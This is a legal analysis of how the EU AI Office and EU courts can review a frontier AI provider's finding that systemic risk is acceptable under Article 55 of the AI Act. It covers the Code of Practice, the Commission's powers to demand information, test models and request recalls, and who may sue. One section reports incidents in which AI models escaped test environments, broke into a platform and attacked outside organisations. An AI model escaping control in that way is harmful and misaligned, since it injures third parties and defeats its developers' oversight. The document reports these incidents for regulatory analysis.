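# How far the EU AI Office and the EU courts can review a frontier AI provider's finding that systemic risk is acceptable

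## The provider's finding and the two reviews it can face

The EU AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended in 2026, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. Part of it already applies, and the whole will be in effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply now. They require the provider, the company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, to examine and reduce the large-scale harms the model could cause. In practice, the provider is the first to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can challenge that decision, and the provider can challenge the Commission before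 the EU courts.

### Which models, and what their providers owe

A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of their training content, and providers of models "with systemic risk" have further obligations.

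The annotated version of the EU AI Act's *Article 55* includes the Article 3(65) definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also affect the EU market significantly, either because the models reach so many people or because they do, or foreseeably could, harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. A model that could guide an amateur through growing a dangerous pathogen would probably meet this definition, while a fault in one retailer's customer-service bot would fall well short of it.

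The AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of *Article 51* sets out two ways for a general-purpose model to be classified as having systemic risk. First, the model may have high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), a count of arithmetic steps. That threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rough marker for a general-purpose model. Second, the Commission may designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

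A provider can contest the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notification that the model falls short of the frontier. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

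The number of companies affected depends on the threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models wrote in July 2025, in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be affected. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP could soon stop singling out the most advanced models, since estimates pointed to hundreds of models above it within a few years. The Commission can amend the threshold, and must do so when necessary.

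Article 55(1) requires these providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the AI Office's acts are legally the Commission's, and a provider that challenges them sues the Commission.

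The second duty is the relevant one here. It requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but sets no level at which mitigation may stop. Article 55 contains no probability of harm, no comparison with other technologies, and no use of the word "acceptable". Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it, and turns systemic risk into a flexible legal category. Christoph Winter, general editor of the first scholarly commentary on these provisions, makes a milder claim. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), Winter says that many of the most consequential provisions allow more than one reasonable interpretation. The text supports both views, at least on the level of risk.

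### From test results to a finding

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how a provider goes from test results to a decision on whether risk is acceptable. The Code is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it, called a signatory, takes on a sequence of commitments, the fourth of which is to decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. This decision is called the acceptance determination.

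Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework that describes and justifies the criteria it will use to judge its models. The Framework also covers the mitigations the signatory expects to need at each level of capability, and when it expects to have a model beyond the highest level it has reached so far. The signatory must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. This timing helps anyone who later reviews the finding, because the provider has recorded its criteria before release. The provider can still revise the criteria, but it must log what it changed and why.

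The signatory then carries out a full assessment, at least once before the model reaches the market. It begins by identifying risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) lists the four that every signatory must include: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The paper notes that these four hardly cover fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under manipulation. The signatory identifies any other risks itself, starting from broad types of harm and deciding which are systemic for its model. It then writes scenarios of how each identified risk could lead to harm. A risk that it leaves off the list gets no acceptance criteria later, unless monitoring or outside information puts it back on.

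The signatory next analyses the risk. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, from incident databases, published research or interviews with experts. It also runs evaluations, which may include red-teaming and "uplift" studies that measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort put into drawing out the model's full ability, because too little of it makes a capable model look harmless. The signatory then models how the harm would come about and estimates its probability and severity. It can choose the form of the estimate. A single word such as "moderate" can be enough, as can a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. In a recital, the signatories also acknowledge the precautionary principle for risks on which the science is incomplete.

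Under Measure 4.1, the signatory uses the estimates to reach a finding. For each identified risk, it defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of model capability. It may add other measures, such as the model's propensities (what it tends to do). At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. If tiers do not suit a risk outside the compulsory four, the signatory may use another criterion. It must explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify why this approach keeps both acceptable.

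The signatory must also apply a safety margin to allow for what its assessment may have missed. The margin must account for the chance that the model will improve after testing, that testers failed to elicit its full capabilities, or that users will get around the safeguards.

The margin a provider allows for weak elicitation can determine whether its model reaches a risk tier. Suppose a provider sets a tier for biological risk at a score of 60% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting tasks, and its model scores 52%. If the provider adds five points for weak elicitation, the adjusted score is 57% and the model stays below the tier. If it adds ten, the adjusted score is 62%, and the provider needs the heavier safeguards it tied to that tier. The provider chose the margin, the tasks and the 60% threshold.

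Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, then before proceeding it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and determination.

The finding reaches the AI Office in the Model Report, which the signatory prepares before placing the model on the market. Under Measure 7.2, the report contains a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It also describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail and how the signatory decided to proceed, including any role outside evaluators played. Under Measure 7.3, the report also contains supporting evidence, namely the evaluation results,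 how testers elicited the model, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A reviewer therefore starts with a fair amount of material, but the signatory has selected and written up nearly all of it.

Current practice falls short of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that companies mainly rely on capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and that they often leave out the safety margin. It also found that methods for judging whether overall risk is acceptable, as signatories must, remain underdeveloped. Among the risks that signatories have to assess, evaluation is perhaps furthest along for biological risk. Even there, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a technical report of October 2026, concludes that providers keep "considerable discretion"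 over how they evaluate, document and communicate the risk. It finds that results are hard to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much.

A regulator would have to treat a missing safety margin differently from one that is arguably too small. The AI Office can see from the report that a margin is missing, and it can object without taking a view on how dangerous the model is. If the provider used a margin of five points where ten would have been wiser, the AI Office can object only by making its own judgment about what the margin should be.

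Providers may never present some of their choices to the regulator as choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, writes that providers decide what "safe" means, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is slightly overstated for signatories, who must provide a justification under Measure 7.2, but they can justify the option they took without mentioning the ones they rejected.

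### The Code's legal status, and the companies outside it

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's first stated objective for the Code is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance with the Act, but the Commission adds that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore carry out every measure in the Code and still be found to have breached Article 55.

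Academic writing sometimes overstates the Code's legal effect. Both *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) say that adherence brings a "presumption of conformity". Article 55(2) reserves that presumption for European harmonised standards (technical standards that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request), and it applies only as far as the standard covers the relevant duty. For codes of practice, the same provision says only that providers "may rely" on them to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms. Where a presumption applies, the Commission must treat the provider as compliant unless it can rebut the presumption. A signatory to the Code has a recognised way to argue that it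 complies, but the Commission may still find the argument insufficient.

Under Article 55(2), a provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". In its FAQ, the European Commission reads this to mean that the provider must present arguments for why its means are adequate. The provider does not have to use the Code's risk tiers or Model Report, but it needs something that serves the same purpose. The Code is the likely point of comparison, since GovAI notes that it informs how the Commission assesses non-signatories' alternatives.

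Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of the law firm William Fry questioned from the start how voluntary the Code was, since signatories that fell short could count on support instead of penalties. The Commission had promised to treat signatories that did not implement everything at once as acting in good faith, but only for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has enforced the obligations in full against signatories and non-signatories alike. The main advantage signatories keep is knowing which documents the AI Office expects and in what form.

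### The Commission's review and the courts' review

Since that date the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures under Articles 91 to 93. Under Article 101 it can also impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) described these powers as the end of the grace period. The Commission has begun to use the mildest of them. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic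 about safety incidents.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had published no decision on whether a provider had met Article 55, and no EU court had given judgment on the provision. Anyone predicting the first decision or judgment has to work from the Act's wording and from how the Commission and the courts have handled comparable decisions in other fields.

In one of the two reviews, the Commission examines a private company's finding. The Commission has technical staff, can obtain access to the model and test it, and has a public responsibility for the outcome. Palumbo (2026), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, writes that under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, private companies assess and mitigate the systemic risks and the Commission is the only supervisor.

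In the other review, judges examine a decision by the Commission. A provider that objects to a decision against it brings an action for annulment before the General Court, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Both courts rule on whether the Commission acted lawfully, which is a different question from whether the model is safe, and neither court tests models.

EU judges have long given public authorities some discretion on complex technical questions, partly because the legislature entrusted those questions to the authorities. That reason does not automatically apply when the Commission reviews a company's judgment of its own product. Perhaps the Commission should also give providers some discretion, but the argument for that has to come from the AI Act.

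Arguments about either review use the same few terms, which a restaurant example can explain. The owner decides that the kitchen is clean enough to open. A health inspector visits, disagrees and closes it, and the owner goes to court.

When the evidence is thin, the side with the burden of proof loses. That is the inspector if the law requires proof that the kitchen is unsafe, and the owner if it requires proof that the kitchen is safe. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. The law might require evidence that the kitchen more likely than not made a customer ill, or it might require something near certainty.

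The standard of review is how closely one person examines another's decision. The inspector could check that the owner had kept the cleaning log properly, or could swab the counters and send the samples to a laboratory. Similarly, the judge could ask whether a sensible inspector could have closed the kitchen based on those results, or could hear experts and decide the matter afresh.

People often confuse the standard of proof with the standard of review because both sound like measures of strictness. The standard of proof applies to facts. A judge could require firm evidence of what was growing on a kitchen's counters and still let the inspector decide how clean a kitchen should be. For an AI model, the facts would include whether it can really help a novice make a pathogen and how reliable the test behind that claim was. Better evidence alone will not settle how much of that help society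 should tolerate.

Whose judgment prevails depends on how strict both reviews are. If the AI Office accepts any finding that a provider has reasoned properly, few disputes will reach a court and the provider's view of acceptable risk will usually stand. If the AI Office forms its own view and the courts examine that view lightly, the Commission's view will usually stand. If both reviews are strict, judges will make much of the decision. The Commission cannot choose freely among these arrangements, because how far it may question a provider's finding depends on what the Act means, and it acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A provider could therefore win its case because the judges decided that the Commission had asked it the wrong question, even if it lost every argument about its model's test scores.

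## The Commission's powers to test and override the finding

The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents, test the model, request changes and impose fines, but it does not let the Commission simply declare a provider's acceptance determination wrong and replace it with its own. In practice, the Commission overrides the finding when it uses one of these powers against a model that the provider considers safe, for example by requesting its withdrawal. Each power has its own conditions, which affect how much the Commission must know before it acts and when the provider can first go to court.

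### Information requests and expert alerts

The Commission will usually start by asking for information. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A signatory of the Code has already submitted its Framework and Model Report, so the Commission will probably be more interested in what those leave out, such as an evaluation the provider ran but did not report, or a larger safety margin it considered and rejected. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

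In practice, requests seem to come in two grades. The AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information", Mätzler reports. If a company ignores such a letter, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Article 91 does not spell out these two steps, but EU competition law has long worked in a similar way.

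A scientific panel of outside experts can also prompt an inquiry. The Commission appoints the panel's 60 members, most of them academics, for renewable terms of 24 months. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned notice that it suspects a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate, but it does not have to. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf.

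The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access to a model or a change. Before an evaluation, this dialogue would cover the provider's internal testing and safeguards. The provider cannot insist on a dialogue at any stage.

### Testing the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The AI Office may test a model to check the provider's compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also test a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert. The words "in particular" mean that it can do so without an alert, and it does not have to seek information under Article 91 first. On either ground, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

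The testers' level of access heavily affects what a test can show. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lets the Commission request access through the interface that customers use, or access to the source code, the servers that host the model and the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). The Commission can also request every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the wording allows for further kinds of access.

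With employee-level access, the AI Office could check whether the provider had tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities (elicitation), which it cannot easily judge from a written report. Testers who can use only the public version may conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability when refusals or filters are blocking it. A provider's staff can often work with versions that have fewer safeguards.

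The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. This prevents the provider from adjusting its model to pass the tests, but the provider may later have to respond to results from experiments it never observed. The Implementing Regulation offers one protection by requiring that the access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A provider could therefore reasonably object if the Commission asked for the model's weights to check something that any customer could see.

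The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could limit the choice of experts, because many people who can evaluate frontier models have recently worked with the companies that build them.

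A provider can submit "reasoned observations" against an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the criteria, and even then it need not. A provider with a plausible but unproven doubt about an expert's independence would therefore probably have to accept the evaluation and raise the doubt later, when contesting the Commission's decision.

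### What the Commission can ask a provider to change

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may make three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate":

- Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54.
- Point (b) covers measures to mitigate risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has left the Commission with a "serious and substantiated concern" that the model poses a systemic risk in the EU.
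- Point (c) covers restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Point (a) covers Article 53, which contains the duties on documentation and copyright, and Article 54, which requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. It does not cover Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission therefore cannot use point (a) to make a provider bring its acceptance determination into line with Article 55. To require better safeguards, it must first evaluate the model and identify a concern serious enough for point (b).

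If the provider whose model scored 52% on laboratory troubleshooting tasks, against a risk tier of 60%, had added no safety margin, the AI Office could see this in the Model Report. But the duty behind the margin comes from Article 55, so the AI Office could not request a margin under point (a). It could test the model itself, or the Commission could pursue a fine, since Article 101 also covers Article 55.

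The Commission can partly get around this gap through the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. For models with systemic risk, that documentation must describe the provider's evaluation methods, its results and any adversarial testing. The Commission can therefore use point (a) to request a fuller account of the tests, but not to request that the provider draw a different conclusion from them.

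The omission may be a drafting slip, because Article 91 mentions Articles 53 and 55 together and Article 92 allows evaluations of compliance with any obligation in the Act. Or it may be deliberate, if the legislature wanted the regulator to test a model before interfering with how a company manages its risks. Either way, a court would probably hesitate to read an extra article into a provision that allows the Commission to impose burdens on companies.

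Point (c) makes the scheme look even odder, because it does not mention an evaluation. Read literally, the text requires the Commission to have evaluation results before requesting a stronger safeguard, but not before requesting a recall.

The difference would probably matter little in practice, because the Commission would struggle to show that recalling a model without testing it was "necessary and appropriate" when it could have evaluated the model first.

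Many disputes may end in a settlement. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate the risk during the structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding "by decision" and declare that there are no further grounds for action. The provider would not have to concede that its original finding was wrong, and no court would need to rule on who decides what risk is acceptable.

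The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), which amended the Act, seems not to have changed these powers over models. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the Omnibus's changes and shows none in Articles 91, 92 and 93. Their wording is also the same as in 2024. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus did seek a larger role for the AI Office, but over AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

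### The provider's right to answer

The provider's procedural rights depend on what the Commission plans to do. When the Commission requests measures from the provider, Article 94 applies the rules that protect companies in ordinary EU product inspections. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and, unless the matter is too urgent, give the provider at least ten working days to be heard first.

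The Implementing Regulation gives the provider fuller rights when the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission may open formal proceedings, but it can use its other powers first, and it can order interim measures in urgent cases. It must then send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may run to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each (very roughly 40,000 words), excluding annexes that only supply evidence.

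Time is likely to be a bigger problem than space. A provider that wanted to answer the Commission's results by rerunning a biological uplift study could hardly recruit participants, run the study and analyse the data in three weeks. It can ask for an extension before the deadline passes, but the Commission may refuse if the delay would harm the investigation, and it may ignore anything that arrives late.

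The provider can see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It then gets every document that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. The Commission normally shows the unredacted file only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass the contents on to the company. This protects rivals whose test data may be in the file, but the engineers who know the model best may have to rely on outsiders to judge whether the Commission's case is sound. The provider cannot see internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel, although the Commission may use what it needs from them to prove an infringement.

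The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time during which a court case is pending. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a decision. It can reopen them later for reasons that include a significant change in the model's systemic risks.

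### Who can go to court, and over what

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company can challenge an act of the Commission only if the act has binding legal effects. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company could not sue over the opening of proceedings or over the Commission's statement of its objections. Those were preparatory steps, and the company could raise its complaints in an action against the final decision. The same reasoning would give roughly these results under the AI Act:

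| Step | Can the provider sue? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | No | It does not bind the provider |
| Simple request for information | Probably not | On Euractiv's account, a fine for silence requires a further request |
| Further request for information | Probably | The provider must answer or risk a fine |
| Decision requesting access to the model | Probably | The provider must give access or risk a fine |
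| Requested measure under Article 93 | Probably, but no court has ruled | See below |
| Opening of proceedings, preliminary findings | No | They prepare a later decision |
| Decision making commitments binding | Yes, though it has little reason to | The provider offered the commitments |
| Fine | Yes | It is a final, binding decision |

The doubt about Article 93 comes from the word "request", because in ordinary language a company can turn down a request. Article 93 also uses the phrase "by decision" for binding commitments but not for requested measures, which suggests that the legislature saw a difference between the two. On this view, a provider that disagreed with a request would refuse, wait for the Commission to fine it, and challenge the fine.

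A request under Article 93 is probably binding. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply with one, and the EU courts look at what an act does, whatever its title. A request to recall a model, backed by a possible fine of 3% of global turnover, changes the provider's legal position. If the provider could not challenge the request directly, it would have to disobey it before any judge considered whether the Commission was right.

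Whether an Article 93 request is binding also affects when a provider must challenge it. A company has two months to challenge a binding act and generally cannot contest it after that. A cautious provider will therefore sue within two months of the request, because if it treats the request as an invitation and waits until it is fined, it could be too late to argue that its model was safe enough.

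People who think the Commission was too lenient will find its decision much harder to challenge than the provider would. A provider can challenge a decision that the Commission addressed to it, but anyone else must usually show that the decision concerns them "directly and individually". Since *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), individual concern has required something that sets the person apart from everyone else, much as if the decision had named them.

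This test is hard to meet when a risk is large-scale. If a model made a pandemic more likely, it would threaten nearly everyone, so hardly anyone could claim to be individually concerned. In *Carvalho* (2021), families who said that climate change was harming them challenged the EU's emissions targets as too weak, and the Court of Justice refused to hear the case because they were not individually concerned. A safety organisation that challenged a lenient decision on an AI model would probably fail for the same reason.

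Often there would be no decision to challenge. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission "may" act, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had a duty to. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model are somewhat better placed, because they can lodge formal complaints. The Commission must let them give their views before closing proceedings that their complaint started, and competition law offers some precedent for complainants suing when the Commission rejects their case. But these companies' interests are commercial and may have little to do with public safety. A member state could also challenge a decision without showing any particular interest, if its government were willing to.

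The courts will therefore hear mainly from providers who think the Commission went too far. A Commission that wants to avoid losing in court has much more reason to be careful about intervening than about leaving a provider's finding alone.

### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in the letters that Mätzler dates to 24 August 2026. Two days later Euractiv quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had first used its new powers that week. She said the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models against theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models in use. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, which probably explains why Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported dozens of recipients.

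The letters followed a run of security incidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) states that Google reported something similar about a Gemini model in September. That month Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

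Reports differ on when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives October, following a Bloomberg report. This may be consistent with the August date, because Virkkunen had said that the August requests on safety did not go to every provider, as the Commission was already in close contact with some. She did not name the recipients. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a mid-October Euronews report that the AI Office had written to the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

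The most likely explanation is that a general round of requests in August came before separate requests about the incidents. The press may also have learned only in October about letters sent earlier. The topics Virkkunen listed in October were almost the same as those she had described in August.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not be a finding that either company had broken the law, and under the reasoning in *IBM*, neither company could challenge that step alone.

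### Whether the Act covers testing at all

The two companies may have a more basic defence. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI models before they reach the market or enter service. According to Recital 25, the Act should support innovation and respect scientific freedom. The European Commission also says in its FAQ that research and development before a model's release falls outside the Act. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the incidents raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

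Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to say that an agent enters service by escaping from its test environment. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

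The comparison does not fit the wording of Article 2(8) very well. The exemption ends when a model is placed on the market or put into service, and the text does not mention effects on the market. Article 2(8) does exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and an agent attacking a real company is certainly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

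The Commission has a better argument in Article 55. The duty to assess and mitigate extends to systemic risks that arise from a model's "development", as well as from its release and use. If the Act ignored everything that happened before release, the word "development" would add little. Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is close to this argument. A provider could reply that the duty begins only at release but then covers risks created earlier.

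Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, even before release, and that Article 2(8) seems to support this. If OpenAI or Anthropic had already been using the escaped model for everyday work, it would be harder to describe everything the model did as testing. The public accounts do not show whether either company was doing so.

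Even if Scannell is right, the exemption covers only the test, not the model's later release. Loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess. Once the provider puts the model on the EU market, the AI Office can ask what it learned from the escape and why it still found the risk acceptable.

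## The view that the AI Office should check process and reasons only

On one view, the AI Office should check only whether the provider followed a sound process, used state-of-the-art methods and gave coherent reasons for finding a risk acceptable. If the provider did, the finding should stand, even if the Commission's staff would have been more cautious.

The provider whose model scored 52% on laboratory troubleshooting tasks, against a risk tier of 60%, might add a safety margin of five points, explain that figure using its earlier tests, and release the model. A scientist at the AI Office might prefer a margin of ten points, which would put the model over the tier. On this view, that preference is not enough to reject the provider's finding, and the scientist would have to show a flaw in how the provider arrived at five.

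### Management-based regulation

The theory behind this view comes from older fields of safety law. Most safety rules tell firms either which equipment and methods to use or what result to achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a third kind, which requires firms to run their own risk process. The firm studies the hazards in its operations, chooses controls and checks that they work, while the government sets general criteria for the plan. According to the abstract of an earlier version (Coglianese and Lazer, 2001), this approach "shifts the locus of policy discretion" from the regulator to the firm.

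Their main example is food safety. Under rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996, a meat or poultry plant must list the hazards at each stage of production and identify the points where it can control them. For each point, the plant sets its own critical limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and must monitor whether it meets the limit, correct failures and keep records. It needs no approval before it starts, but inspectors can later read the plan and records and take their own samples. The Code works in much the same way, with risk tiers in place of critical limits and the Model Report in place of the plant's records.

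Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach where the regulator cannot easily measure the harm that firms cause or prevent, and where firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technical rule to suit them. Frontier AI fits fairly well. A regulator cannot measure how many pandemics a provider's precautions have prevented. The few companies that build these models work in broadly similar ways, but their methods change so fast that a law prescribing particular tests could soon be out of date.

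Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that uniform performance tests suit general-purpose models badly because people use the models for so many things. Their example from the AI Act is Article 9, which requires risk management for high-risk AI systems, but the reasoning seems to fit Article 55 at least as well.

The record in other fields is encouraging but mixed. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in US states that made firms plan to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food safety rules came in, but they add that good results are never guaranteed. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, by Coglianese and Nash, concludes that such strategies are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection. Food poisoning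 is common enough for researchers to see whether a rule is working. If providers' risk processes were too weak to prevent a rare catastrophe, there might be no statistics to show it until the catastrophe happened.

### The arguments for leaving a sound finding alone

**Article 55 sets no limit on how much risk may remain after mitigation.** *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) contrasts AI regulation with aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. An aviation regulator can reject a design for exceeding that rate. If the AI Office rejected a well-reasoned finding only because the remaining risk was too high, it would be enforcing a limit that the legislature never adopted.

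The legislature did not give the choice to providers either, which weakens the argument. Levy and Perl themselves want a public authority to set the acceptable probability of failure, which they regard as a normative decision, and to leave only measurement to technical methods.

**The Code lets providers choose their criteria.** Under Measure 4.1, a signatory defines its own risk tiers and justifies them. It would be odd for the Commission to publish a code that invites companies to do this and then replace their tiers with its own. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers set their own acceptable level of risk, but argues that fixing the criteria in advance stops them from changing that level just before a release. This protection is real but slightly weaker than CSET claims, because a provider can still revise its Framework before a release.

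The Code also requires the tiers and the safety margin to be "appropriate", so the AI Office can review whether they are. The argument has little force for companies outside the Code, such as Meta, which had said it would not sign, according to CSET.

**The provider knows the model best.** It trained the model, saw it fail and fixed some of the failures, and its staff can run experiments that an outsider would not think of. Coglianese and Lazer say that one advantage of management-based regulation is that it leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risks and the possible controls. The AI Office started at a disadvantage. In their July 2025 statement on the European Commission's safety chapter, the lead drafters wrote that the office's staff were exceptional but few, and that its AI safety unit should grow to 100 people.

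A provider's knowledge of its model is a good reason to respect its judgment on technical matters, such as whether a test score reflects a real ability or a flaw in the test, but it gives the provider no special authority on how much danger the public should bear. Carey accepts that relying on providers' expertise looks reasonable at first, but warns that they may narrow systemic risk to whatever they can measure and model by technical means. They could leave out harm to democracy, for example, because nobody has a good benchmark for it.

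**The methods are immature.** Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes to a request's form that kept its meaning made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Suppose a provider finds that its model refuses 97% of dangerous biology questions, and the AI Office rewords the questions and gets 88%. They could get these results without either making a mistake. Signatories to the European Commission's Code recognise that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge". When competent experts can disagree this much, a different result from the AI Office does not by itself show that the provider broke the law.

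It may still show that the provider's safety margin was too small. If rewording a question can move the result by nine points, a careful provider should allow for that. The immaturity of the methods is therefore a much better defence for a provider that allowed for the uncertainty than for one that only reported its best figure.

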